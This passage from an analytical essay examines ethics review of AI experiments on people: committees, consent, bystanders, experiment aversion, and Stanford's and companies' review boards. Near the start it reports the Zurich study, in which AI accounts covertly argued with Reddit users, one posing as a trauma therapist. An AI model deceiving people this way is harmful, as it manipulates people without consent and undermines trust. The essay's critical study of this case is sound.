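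Public anger then had more effect than the committee had. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with the university's claim that none of its researchers had been working on the study when it ran. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. That would help with researchers who come back to the committee, but the announcement did not make the committee's advice binding.

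In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that she would have asked whether the Reddit study posed no more risk than daily life, whether any other method could answer its question, and whether the knowledge was worth going without consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let people withdraw their data. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist, which she thought would probably have meant the study was not low-risk.

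The later experiment by Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion for eight weeks on people who had joined a study, which weakens the claim that the r/ChangeMyView researchers had to deceive people who had not. It was not a complete substitute, because its participants were paid to use a chatbot in private, while r/ChangeMyView users debate in public and think they are talking to one another. The harm on r/ChangeMyView may also extend beyond the people who received replies. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the AI comments, suggests that rules based on individual consent can miss harm to a community, such as members no longer trusting that they are arguing with people.

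### Timing, borders and private companies

Hurst's difficulty in foreseeing the therapist illustrates a general problem that WHO identified in its 2026 report on health research. Committees examine research before it starts, but many of the risks of AI appear later. A model's bias may show up only in use, or researchers may find a new purpose for a dataset after the committee has approved the first one. Committees are meant to keep reviewing studies as they proceed, but WHO found that they often neglect this for lack of resources. In the United States, the last revision of the Common Rule reduced the continuing review required, so studies that qualify for expedited review normally need no yearly check.

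The second problem is that committees are local, while AI research often crosses borders. A study with partners in five countries may need five approvals, and the committees may make conflicting demands. A company that experiments on a social media platform may have no partner institution in most of the countries where its participants live, so it is unclear which committee there should review the study. WHO suggests joint reviews as a remedy. Within the United States, the Common Rule requires institutions that work together on a federally funded study to rely on a single board in most cases. Countries would have to agree on standards before they could do the same.

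Companies might not submit their research for ethics review. WHO gives several reasons: they are not used to doing so, they want to protect trade secrets, committees work too slowly for them, or the work does not legally count as research on people. Some use internal committees or pay outside ones, which WHO considers a potentially poor substitute. Projects involving public bodies can also go ahead without ethics approval. When Britain's National Health Service gave identifiable patient records to the AI company DeepMind, the two relied on what they called implied consent, and no research ethics committee approved the project.

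The speed of AI development makes these gaps more serious. WHO notes that an AI product can reach the market within 12 months of the research behind it, whereas a drug may take a decade. One supplier of electronic health records had 60 clinical uses of AI in development within a year, too many for any committee of volunteers to examine each one closely.

WHO also found that many committees lack training, money for outside advice, and members who understand AI. Committees at universities that do a lot of AI research tend to be better equipped than government ones. Overloaded members may end up treating review as a formality.

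Its suggested remedies include training, outside experts and more attention to studies after they begin. A committee could also sort projects by risk, scrutinise the most dangerous and send the rest through a faster process. WHO does not prescribe this, and many committees lack the expertise to judge how risky an AI project is. Researchers could submit an independent risk assessment, but someone on the committee would still have to recognise a bad one.

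To reach research that committees never see, WHO wants help from funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to health data. A journal can refuse to publish research that has had no ethics review, and a data holder can refuse to share records for it. This could work well on a company that wants a publication or hospital data, but it gives no leverage over one that tests a chatbot on its own users and keeps the results private.

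WHO regards committees' inability to assess "downstream social consequences" as a shortcoming, but in the United States the Common Rule requires boards to leave long-range effects out of their decisions. Training American board members to predict such effects would achieve little unless the government also changed the rule.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already made most of these complaints in *Looking before we leap* (2022), written with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The report described committees that were short of expertise, struggled with harms that emerged during a project, and could not see how companies reviewed their own research. It recommended reviewing high-risk projects in several stages and asking researchers to describe the wider social impact of their work. WHO was still describing the same problems four years later,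 which suggests that recommendations alone had changed little.

### The record in medicine

Giving committees more AI tests to review makes sense only if they do their existing work reasonably well. Evidence from medicine, their main field, raises doubts about their consistency.

Green, Lowery and colleagues submitted one study to the review boards of 43 American veterans' clinics and reported the results in *Impact of Variation in Institutional Review Board Practice on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). The study only observed care, so its risks were low and nearly identical at every clinic. One board exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per clinic. Most of the changes the boards requested were to the wording of consent documents.

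Some disagreement between boards is reasonable because they serve different communities, but they also disagree about basic levels of risk. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (Shah, Whittle and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey of 188 board chairs about research on children. For an allergy skin test, 23% of the chairs chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. Experienced chairs who disagree this much about a skin test are unlikely to agree about the risks of using a companion chatbot for six months.

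Boards can also approve studies they should reject. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel and sent a study plan to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, one of them calling it unsafe, but the third approved it. A developer that can choose its own board has a reason to look for a lenient one.

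The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how much harm boards prevent, though Congress made them a central part of federal policy half a century ago. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 studies in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*. The studies described how boards were organised, how long they took and how much they varied, but gave little evidence of whether they protected participants. GAO's 2023 report, *Institutional Review Boards: Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight and Examine Effectiveness*, found that federal agencies inspected relatively few of the roughly 2,300 US boards and had not worked out whether they were inspecting enough. It recommended that HHS bring experts together to find ways of measuring the boards' effectiveness.

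Measuring how well ethics boards work is hard because a study that a board rejects never takes place, so nobody can count the injuries it would have caused. But researchers could measure some intermediate steps. They could send the same AI trial to 20 boards and see how many noticed a planted flaw, or test whether participants understood a consent form better after a board had revised it.

### Critics and defenders

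American critics draw different conclusions from this record. The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials extended rules written for medicine to the social sciences without finding out what harm social scientists did or listening to their objections. His argument is relevant to AI because a chatbot trial often resembles a survey or a classroom experiment more than a drug trial. The law professor Carl Schneider goes further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015), arguing that boards prevent little harm, delay valuable research and censor people's questions without being accountable to anyone, and that reform cannot fix this.

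Simon Whitney, a physician, would keep the boards but loosen the rules they must follow. In *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), he stresses that people die while useful research is delayed. One of his examples is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of heart attack treatments, which American consent requirements slowed. The trial found that aspirin combined with a clot-dissolving drug cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks from 13.2% to 8.0%. If 10,000 patients a month could benefit from such a treatment, each month's delay in adopting it would lead to about 520 more deaths.

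The calculation is correct, but it is based on a treatment that turned out to work. Before a trial, nobody knows whether a new drug or chatbot will help, and delaying a harmful one protects people. The argument is strongest for low-risk studies of things already in wide use, such as the Michigan checklist, where review could prevent little harm to patients. It is weaker for a company that wants to try a new therapy chatbot on suicidal teenagers.

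Defenders answer that the critics count the burdens of review and overlook the abuses it deters. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher listed 22 ethically doubtful studies in *Ethics and Clinical Research*, most of them by researchers at respected institutions. Few investigators would now propose such studies to a board, and a count of rejected studies would not include those never proposed. Other changes since the 1960s, including lawsuits, journals' policies and patients' expectations, must also deserve some of the credit. The Tuskegee syphilis study suggests that the choice of reviewers is what matters. In 1969 a panel convened by the CDC and made up mostly of doctors reviewed the study and let it continue.

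In *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019), Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues support ethics review but want evidence of what it achieves. That evidence would also show boards which parts of review they could drop. Others think that review, like a parachute, so obviously works that it needs no trial.

The other main defence is that people take part in research because they trust someone to have checked it. This is plausible, but that trust is hard to separate from trust in doctors and universities. The Reddit case is a small example. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView had helped with several earlier studies. After the Zurich experiment, they told Retraction Watch that they were still happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who asked first.

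## Consent, and people who never agreed to the test

The usual conditions for a medical trial are informed consent, the right to withdraw, benefits that justify the risks, and a fair selection of participants. A trial that compares treatments should also have *equipoise*, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. A test of an AI application can usually meet these conditions, though some are harder to meet than in medicine. But the conditions mostly protect participants, and a test can also harm people who never joined it.

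### What participants need to know

WHO lists what researchers may need to tell participants in health studies of AI tools, in language a layperson can follow:

- that AI plays a central part in the study
- the tool's risks and benefits, such as a language model's tendency to invent facts, and its error rate if known
- what type of model it is, roughly how it works and what evidence supports it
- which outside companies helped to develop it, and whether they will see the data
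- whether anyone may use the data after the study, for example to train another model
- that nobody can erase data once some models have absorbed it, and that such a model could reveal it to others

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires much less. WHO does not think that participants always need to know how the algorithm reaches its decisions. People consent to trials of medicines that nobody fully understands, and an explanation might not affect their choice. An error rate is more useful, because a tenant who learns that a chatbot gets one deadline in fifty wrong can decide to check every deadline with the court.

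Researchers may not know the error rate, since measuring it can be the purpose of the test. They can say so, and give the figure from a silent run if they have done one.

A chatbot can handle the consent process. In a small, non-randomised study that WHO describes, the process took 44 minutes with a chatbot and 76 in person, and nearly all participants passed a quiz on what they had learned. But WHO warns that people might treat such a conversation like the terms and conditions on a website.

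Companies can also make it harder for participants to speak up. McKee notes that some companies ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before trying a new language model. Even if the agreement lets them report harm, participants may not understand the legal wording and may stay silent for fear of being sued or losing their payment.

### Leaving a test

A tenant can leave a chatbot trial as easily as a patient can leave a drug trial, but if the developer has already trained a model on her messages, the developer cannot simply remove them from the model. WHO suggests telling people this before they join. With simpler systems, such as those that follow written rules, researchers can offer to delete a person's data on request. A developer could avoid much of the problem by keeping trial messages out of its training data until participants have had time to change their minds.

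Some participants cannot avoid the application by leaving the study. If a housing office moves all its casework to an AI tool, a clerk who leaves the study can stop the researchers from using her data, but she still has to use the tool to do her job.

### Equipoise, risk and selection

Equipoise ensures that researchers do not knowingly give anyone the worse treatment. WHO warns that a good result on past data does not show that a tool will improve on current practice, so such a result does not make it wrong to withhold the tool from a control group. It cites a randomised trial in which an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but deaths and length of hospital stay did not change.

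Equipoise also depends on which outcome is measured. In the Turkish school experiment, students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, though anyone who watched only the practice sessions would have thought it unfair to deny students the chatbot.

Whether experts are uncertain about a product's value also depends on what people would otherwise use. A symptom checker may be worse than a doctor and better than nothing, so experts could be uncertain about its value in a village without a clinic but not in a city with several. If developers follow that reasoning, they will test their least proven products on the people with the worst services.

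People who never agreed to a test may never benefit from the product. WHO says that groups who take part in research should be able to get the resulting products at an affordable price. But the newest version of ChatGPT cost $200 a month in late 2025, and WHO estimates that more than half the world's population earns less than that. A correct diagnosis is also of little use to a patient who cannot get treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* says that philosophers have written surprisingly little about when it is acceptable to put some people at risk for the benefit of others.

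Selection can also be unfair because it leaves people out. The easiest people to recruit for an online trial have good internet access, and they may resemble the people in the model's training data. The application then looks better than it is, and the people left out discover its faults after release. Recruiting more widely also has risks. McKee notes that developers have sought images of racial minorities to make image recognition less biased, and that the same communities may suffer if the police use the improved systems. He also asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them.

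### A grading tool and the pupils

Suppose a school tests an AI tool that suggests marks for essays. Ten teachers give informed consent. They teach 1,000 pupils, whose marks decide who gets into an advanced class. The table shows how many pupils receive a mark that is too low.

| Pupils | Teachers alone | Teachers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 200 who speak another language at home | 6 (3%) | 12 (6%) |
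| 800 others | 24 (3%) | 8 (1%) |
| All 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) |

The tool reduces errors by a third overall but doubles them for pupils who speak another language at home. The teachers save time, but pupils can lose a place in the advanced class because of an error. The pupils are affected third parties, and nobody asked them or their parents for consent.

Under the Common Rule, the pupils' protection depends largely on what the researchers record. If they record named pupils' marks, the pupils are human subjects, and their parents would normally have to give permission. If they record only how long the teachers take and how often they accept the tool's suggestions, the pupils are not subjects, although the tool affects them in the same way. Even when the pupils are subjects, the study might be exempt as research on normal educational practices if it is unlikely to harm their opportunity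 to learn.

Research ethicists call people in this position *bystanders*. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* (2008) explains that some writers have questioned whether boards should consider bystanders at all, because the federal rules mention only minimising risks to subjects. Others reply that researchers have a duty to avoid harming anyone. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026) confirms that US rules still set no specific limit on risks to non-participants and do not require their consent. It cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that bystanders matter morally as much as participants.

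The question became urgent when an expert panel considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus, since the volunteers might infect others. According to The Hastings Center, the panel concluded that such a trial could be justified in principle if it adequately protected both volunteers and bystanders. It advised against a trial at the time because the work might not speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risk to either group. Drawing on their work for the panel, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues argue in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that existing regulation deals poorly with such risks. Their proposal for contentious trials includes a public ethics opinion, according to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*.

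*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes three ways to deal with risks to bystanders, and a school testing an essay-marking tool could adapt all of them. Researchers can ask the people at risk, or their community, for consent, as the school could ask parents. They can isolate the volunteers until they are no longer infectious, which protects others but is hard on the volunteers. Teachers could mark every essay before they see the tool's suggestion, and count only their own mark. That protects the pupils but uses up the time the tool was supposed to save. Researchers can also monitor infections in the area and check the genes of the virus to see whether it came from the study. The school could record every mark that the tool changed, to trace and correct errors before deciding who gets into the advanced class.

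Sometimes researchers cannot know who the bystanders are. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* discusses studies in which participants carry sensors that also pick up the people around them. One participant worried that location tracking could create legal risks for undocumented immigrants travelling with the person being tracked. A companion chatbot also collects information about other people when a user describes a friend's illness or pastes in a partner's messages.

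### Permission for a whole community

Measuring effects on institutions often means randomising whole schools or towns, and individual residents cannot opt out of their town's assignment to receive a chatbot. The Ottawa Statement of 2012, the main guidance on such trials in health research, keeps individual consent as the default. Under this guidance, researchers who cannot reach people before randomising the sites should seek their consent afterwards, but before those people receive the intervention or provide data.

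Under the statement, researchers should also get a *gatekeeper's* permission if a trial could substantially affect a group's interests. A gatekeeper is someone with legitimate authority over the group, such as a head teacher or a mayor. Their permission does not replace consent from individuals.

A committee may waive individual consent if the trial would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal. The Common Rule has a similar waiver, which must also not harm people's rights or welfare, and researchers should tell people about the study afterwards where appropriate. The school would probably not qualify, because it can easily write to parents.

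A second, looser waiver in the Common Rule covers studies of public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve. It requires only that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and does not require minimal risk. A city could therefore ask to test a housing chatbot on its tenants without their consent, even if bad advice might cause some of them to lose their homes. The board would still have to find the study's risks reasonable.

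Representatives can speak for a community when individual consent is impossible, but it is hard to decide how much power they should have. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council spoke for benefit recipients, and the city overruled it. With a veto, this council of up to 15 people could have blocked a system that, as far as anyone knew then, might have spared many recipients a needless investigation.

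### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) applies the ethics of experiments to general release as well. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to know its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Society discovers some effects of an experimental technology only by using it, so introducing it is an experiment whether or not anyone measures the results. Like Collingridge, van de Poel concludes that it is better to introduce such technologies in small steps, as a deliberate experiment.

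The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had proposed informed consent as the main test of such experiments. Van de Poel gives several reasons why this does not work. It may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if it were possible, each of them would have a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. In medicine, a patient who refuses a drug usually decides only about her own body, but a nuclear accident would affect a whole region. The information people need to consent may also not exist yet.

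Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for people who cannot be asked individually. Van de Poel replies that the veto problem may return if the group has to be unanimous, and he doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent.

He therefore went back to the four principles that bioethicists commonly use, and checked how the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule apply them. He then translated those requirements into 16 conditions for new technology:

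| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | First use other reasonable ways to learn about risks and benefits. Monitor the risks while protecting privacy. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. Contain the risks. Scale up gradually. Stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in. Do not weaken society's ability to recover from surprises. |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. Make clear who is responsible for what. |
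| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people in the experiment. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Let people influence how the experiment is set up, run and stopped. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | Leave out vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. Share risks and benefits fairly. Make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. |

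The autonomy conditions replace individual consent. A democratic body approves the technology for everyone. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, the other autonomy conditions and the justice conditions protect individuals. For a housing chatbot, the elected council might vote on it in public, tenants' groups might help write the stopping rule, and the telephone line might stay open for anyone who prefers it. Amsterdam's welfare pilot met several of the conditions, since it was small, monitored and easy to stop. But officials were accused of merely informing the city council shortly before it started, which would amount to skipping democratic approval.

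The right to withdraw does not protect a tenant who never uses the chatbot but still waits in the longer queue it causes. Her protection depends entirely on the vote and on the harm being shared fairly.

The framework is also hard to enforce. Any developer can claim reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. Van de Poel deliberately chose this weak test because nobody can accurately weigh a new technology's risks and benefits in advance. He presents the conditions as a basis for argument rather than a checklist, and accepts that stronger moral reasons can override them, so a regulator would need more definite criteria.

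Its scope is also uncertain, since van de Poel admits that it is hard to say when a technology stops being experimental. People have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that gives them little experience for judging whether the waste will stay safe for 10,000 years. A chatbot that gets a new model every few months might remain experimental for as long as it exists. And if a company releases it in a hundred countries at once, no single democratic body can approve it.

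### The case for more experiments

The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer worries about the opposite mistake of objecting to a test while accepting the same change without one. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the education company Pearson, which randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and one did not. The press criticised Pearson for experimenting on students, although probably nobody would have complained if it had shown the messages to everyone. The students who did not see the messages attempted more problems than those who did.

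Her argument applies when nobody knows which of two policies is better and people would accept either. If an organisation runs an experiment that gives half of them one policy and half the other, nobody gets a policy they would find unacceptable. They haven't consented to the experiment, but the organisation could also have given everyone the same policy without their consent, so anyone who demands consent for the experiment should demand it for the policy too.

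Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to find out whether people reason consistently about this. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections. Some read that he would print safety precautions on doctors' badges, others that he would display them on posters, and the rest that he would assign patients at random to one or the other. The badges scored an average of 3.93 on a scale of appropriateness from 1 to 5, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

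The pattern appeared in eight of the nine subject areas, all except basic income. Doctors and other health workers showed it as strongly as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

In *Experimentation Aversion* (2019), Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn objected to the statistics. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns them at random is unacceptable to 60%, none of whom dislikes experiments as such. The fair comparison is between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. They estimated both for seven of the nine subject areas and found almost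 no difference (3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies). They added that only the version of the hospital story with the experiment revealed that the director knew of two life-saving measures and was withholding one from each patient.

Meyer's team disputed this reanalysis and then ran the fairer comparison. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of the five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. However, while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

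The dispute continued with *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023), which describes seven replications with 5,200 people. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* explains that only the exact repetition of an original study found the aversion. The other six replications changed details such as the wording and the possible answers, and did not find it. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that these six had changed too many things at once to show which change mattered, and that some of the measures in those replications did find the aversion. Most likely, only some descriptions of an experiment put people off.

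People's choices may also differ from their moral judgements. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When asked which way of promoting the programme was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose an experiment. But when other participants made a choice that could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small group of officials and other practitioners. They had some reason to want the results, because they might later earn money by predicting them. They were also choosing for households that might have felt differently.

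Public opinion is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to testing than Meyer and colleagues feared. Their moral argument does not depend on how many people make the mistake, but they accept that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. The argument is strongest when an organisation is about to introduce an application anyway, and weakest when a test creates a risk that nobody would otherwise face, or adds deception, as the Zurich experiment on Reddit did.

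### Rules that reward skipping the test

Suppose 5% of a city's 10,000 tenants miss a deadline in a normal year, and a new chatbot would raise that to 7% among tenants who get it. If the city gives it to a randomly chosen half, about 100 more tenants will miss a deadline, and comparing the halves will almost certainly reveal the problem. If the city gives it to everyone, about 200 more will miss a deadline, and officials may blame a bad year. If the city's work falls under research rules, the trial may need a committee's approval and consent forms while the full release needs neither, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the city to skip the trial.

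One remedy is to make low-risk tests easier to run when they compare options that an organisation could lawfully introduce without asking anyone. Another, closer to van de Poel's view, is to require more before a release. In the lecture *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) said that organisations such as health systems, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they can decide at random who gets what. Otherwise they rely on the intuitions of whoever is in charge. She told Nautilus, in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, that running a company or a hospital does not give anyone magical knowledge of what works.

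The two remedies are compatible. A city could be required to show an independent reviewer either a plan for a trial or a good reason for releasing the chatbot without one, so it couldn't avoid review by calling its experiment a launch. The reviewer could waive individual consent for a low-risk comparison and insist on it where bad advice might lead to someone losing their home.

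## Review boards and other oversight proposed for AI

Stanford University set up a second panel in 2020 to consider the long-range effects of research because American review boards leave these effects out of their decisions. Some technology companies also have internal boards, and scholars and campaigners have proposed other forms of oversight, including a licensing agency and representatives for the people AI systems evaluate.

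### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) gets its influence from grant money. Researchers who win a grant from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) do not receive it until they have completed the review. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* and the instructions for applicants, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, describe these steps:

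1. The researchers attach a statement of about one page to their grant proposal. For each risk to society, they describe what could go wrong once the work leaves the laboratory, name a principle for dealing with it, and say how they will apply that principle in the project.
2. HAI judges the proposals on academic merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR.
3. A panel from several disciplines reads each proposal and statement. It may point out further risks, suggest precautions or recommend people to consult.
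4. The researchers reply in writing and commit themselves to any new precautions. The exchange takes one to two weeks.
5. The panel sends HAI a recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, HAI's leadership makes the final decision.

A team building a chatbot for tenants might write that landlords could use it to draft threatening letters. The team might state the principle that a tool for tenants should not help anyone intimidate them, and promise to test, before publishing the chatbot, whether it refuses such requests. The team would leave out risks to tenants in its own trial, because the ordinary review board handles those.

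In 2021–22 the panel had two staff members and seven faculty members, from fields including sociology, philosophy, history and computer science. Stanford wants the panel to act as "a coach, not a reviewer". It can tell HAI that a project's benefits do not outweigh its risks, but it has no veto.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and the organisers then surveyed and interviewed researchers who had gone through the process. All were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure is 37% to 77%, which corresponds to about 15 people out of 26, so the true share could be well under half.

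The survey also asked people to judge a process that controlled their funding, which gave them a reason to be polite. An "influence" could mean a new research plan or one extra sentence. Above all, nobody measured whether the review prevented any harm. That would be very hard, but HAI could measure an intermediate step, whether the panel's comments improve the teams' plans. It could give the comments to a random half of the teams and ask outside experts to rate every team's final plan without knowing which teams had received them. With 80 teams in each group, this experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations in the ratings.

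Individual cases suggest that the panel changes some projects. Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes a team that wanted to put sensors in buildings. The panel worried that future employers in a building might misuse the sensors, a risk the team had not thoroughly considered. The team then clarified its privacy safeguards, began to consider new ways to anonymize the data, and expanded its research into how people wanted others to use their data.

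Another team was building an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing its statement, the team realised that someone could use the algorithm to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions than the team had offered. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help.

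Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The risk that users would misapply or misunderstand the tool came up in only 23%, although the Oxford study of medical advice found that such errors can cancel out most of a model's knowledge. Environmental damage was not among the seven most common risks.

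The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and required a one-page statement. It also listed the panel's recommendations among the criteria for choosing winners, so a team might now lose a grant because of a bad review. An overview from Stanford University (2023) said that other parts of the university were exploring the process and that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using it as a model.

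The main weakness is limited follow-up after HAI pays. Winners must submit a final report on their findings, impact, plans and publications, but the call does not require them to say whether they kept their promises to the panel. The panel also reads proposals before there is an application to test, so it has to rely on forecasts. If the research later becomes a product, nobody has to send the panel the test results.

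### Boards inside companies

Companies' boards can examine tests that university boards never see. According to Microsoft Research, Microsoft has run a research ethics programme since 2013, and its review board has been on the US government's register since 2017, though registration is not a mark of quality. The programme trains and advises Microsoft teams doing academic research with people or their data, and reviews their studies. Stanford's organisers note that the programme counts risks to society as part of protecting human subjects, which a board bound by the Common Rule could not easily do.

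The programme appears to be active. Microsoft updated its public page in July 2025, and in June it had revised Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025), which prompt researchers to think about the effects of using a particular dataset. The questions are voluntary and direct researchers to the board for an official review. The programme's page gives registration numbers but not members' names or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the board refuses approval.

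Microsoft uses a different process for a chatbot it plans to sell. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central check before release to verify that teams have dealt with the risks. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) also describes a programme for sensitive uses and emerging technologies. The *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds an alliance with 18 universities whose researchers attack systems to find faults. These researchers bring outside expertise, but finding a fault does not give a university the power to delay a launch.

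Checks before release cannot show how every customer will use a product. In September 2025 The Guardian reported that Microsoft had restricted the Israeli military's use of some of its technology, after journalists revealed that it had been used in the mass surveillance of Palestinians. An earlier company review had reportedly found no breach of Microsoft's terms. Microsoft had the power to cut off a customer but used it only after outsiders supplied the evidence.

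Google DeepMind has a long-standing internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. It assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Its two chairs are the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility. The page lists no other members and no decisions. A second council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful AI.

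A "Launch Review forum" at DeepMind has the formal power to approve new models (Google, 2026). Google reviews applications built on those models separately, through central risk experts and several other forums. Another body, of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements these reviews. The Launch Review forum can presumably stop a launch, which Stanford's panel cannot do, but the company making the decision also profits from the launch.

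*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which is closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. Moving staff does not necessarily abolish a council, and a central team might have more influence over other parts of Google. But Google could make or reverse the change without asking anyone outside the company.

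Google had also tried an outside council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on 26 March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

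The dispute was over the council's membership, but its design was also weak. Eight people meeting every three months could have examined only a few products, and Google had no duty to follow their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days, which would have been harder to do if the council had had a fixed term and published rules for choosing members.

### Boards that classify risk by precedent

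Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas want to make review boards part of AI law. Their paper, *A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI*, starts from the problem that nobody can list in advance all the abilities and risks of a fast-changing technology. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), they argue that medicine faced the same problem in the twentieth century and solved it with expert boards, which applied general ethical principles and learned from earlier cases.

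They propose two changes. The first extends a board's protection to direct users, third parties on whom a system acts, and populations affected by its widespread use. The reason is that the Belmont principles of respect, beneficence and justice were meant for people in a study, whereas AI mostly affects people outside one. In the earlier example of the essay-marking tool, the board would protect the pupils as fully as the teachers, whether or not a researcher recorded the pupils' names.

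The second change Llopis and his colleagues propose is to let expert boards decide which of the EU AI Act's risk levels fits each system, using earlier decisions as precedents. The Act instead lists high-risk uses in an annex.

Meuwese and colleagues' proposal for Dutch algorithms would work in a similar way to the following example. Suppose a board rules that a housing chatbot is high-risk because a wrong deadline can make someone lose their home. A year later, the board applies the same reasoning to a chatbot for disability benefits, since someone who misses a deadline there can lose their income. A third product fills in and submits the forms itself. The earlier rulings only partly apply, because the tenant may never see the mistake, so the board writes a new one. The board handles all three cases without any change to the law.

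This is quicker than passing a new law each time, but it should be compared with the whole existing system. The European Commission can already add uses to the high-risk list, within the areas the Act covers, without a new law.

The paper's example of a success is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists developed decades after the medical rules took shape. Existing review handled the uses that resembled earlier treatments. Researchers tested a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease in ordinary clinical trials, for example, and American regulators approved it in 2023. But review boards did not settle the hardest question, whether to create babies from edited embryos. Congress barred the FDA from considering applications for such trials in December 2015 and has repeatedly renewed the ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited,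 and investigators later said that he had forged his ethics approval.

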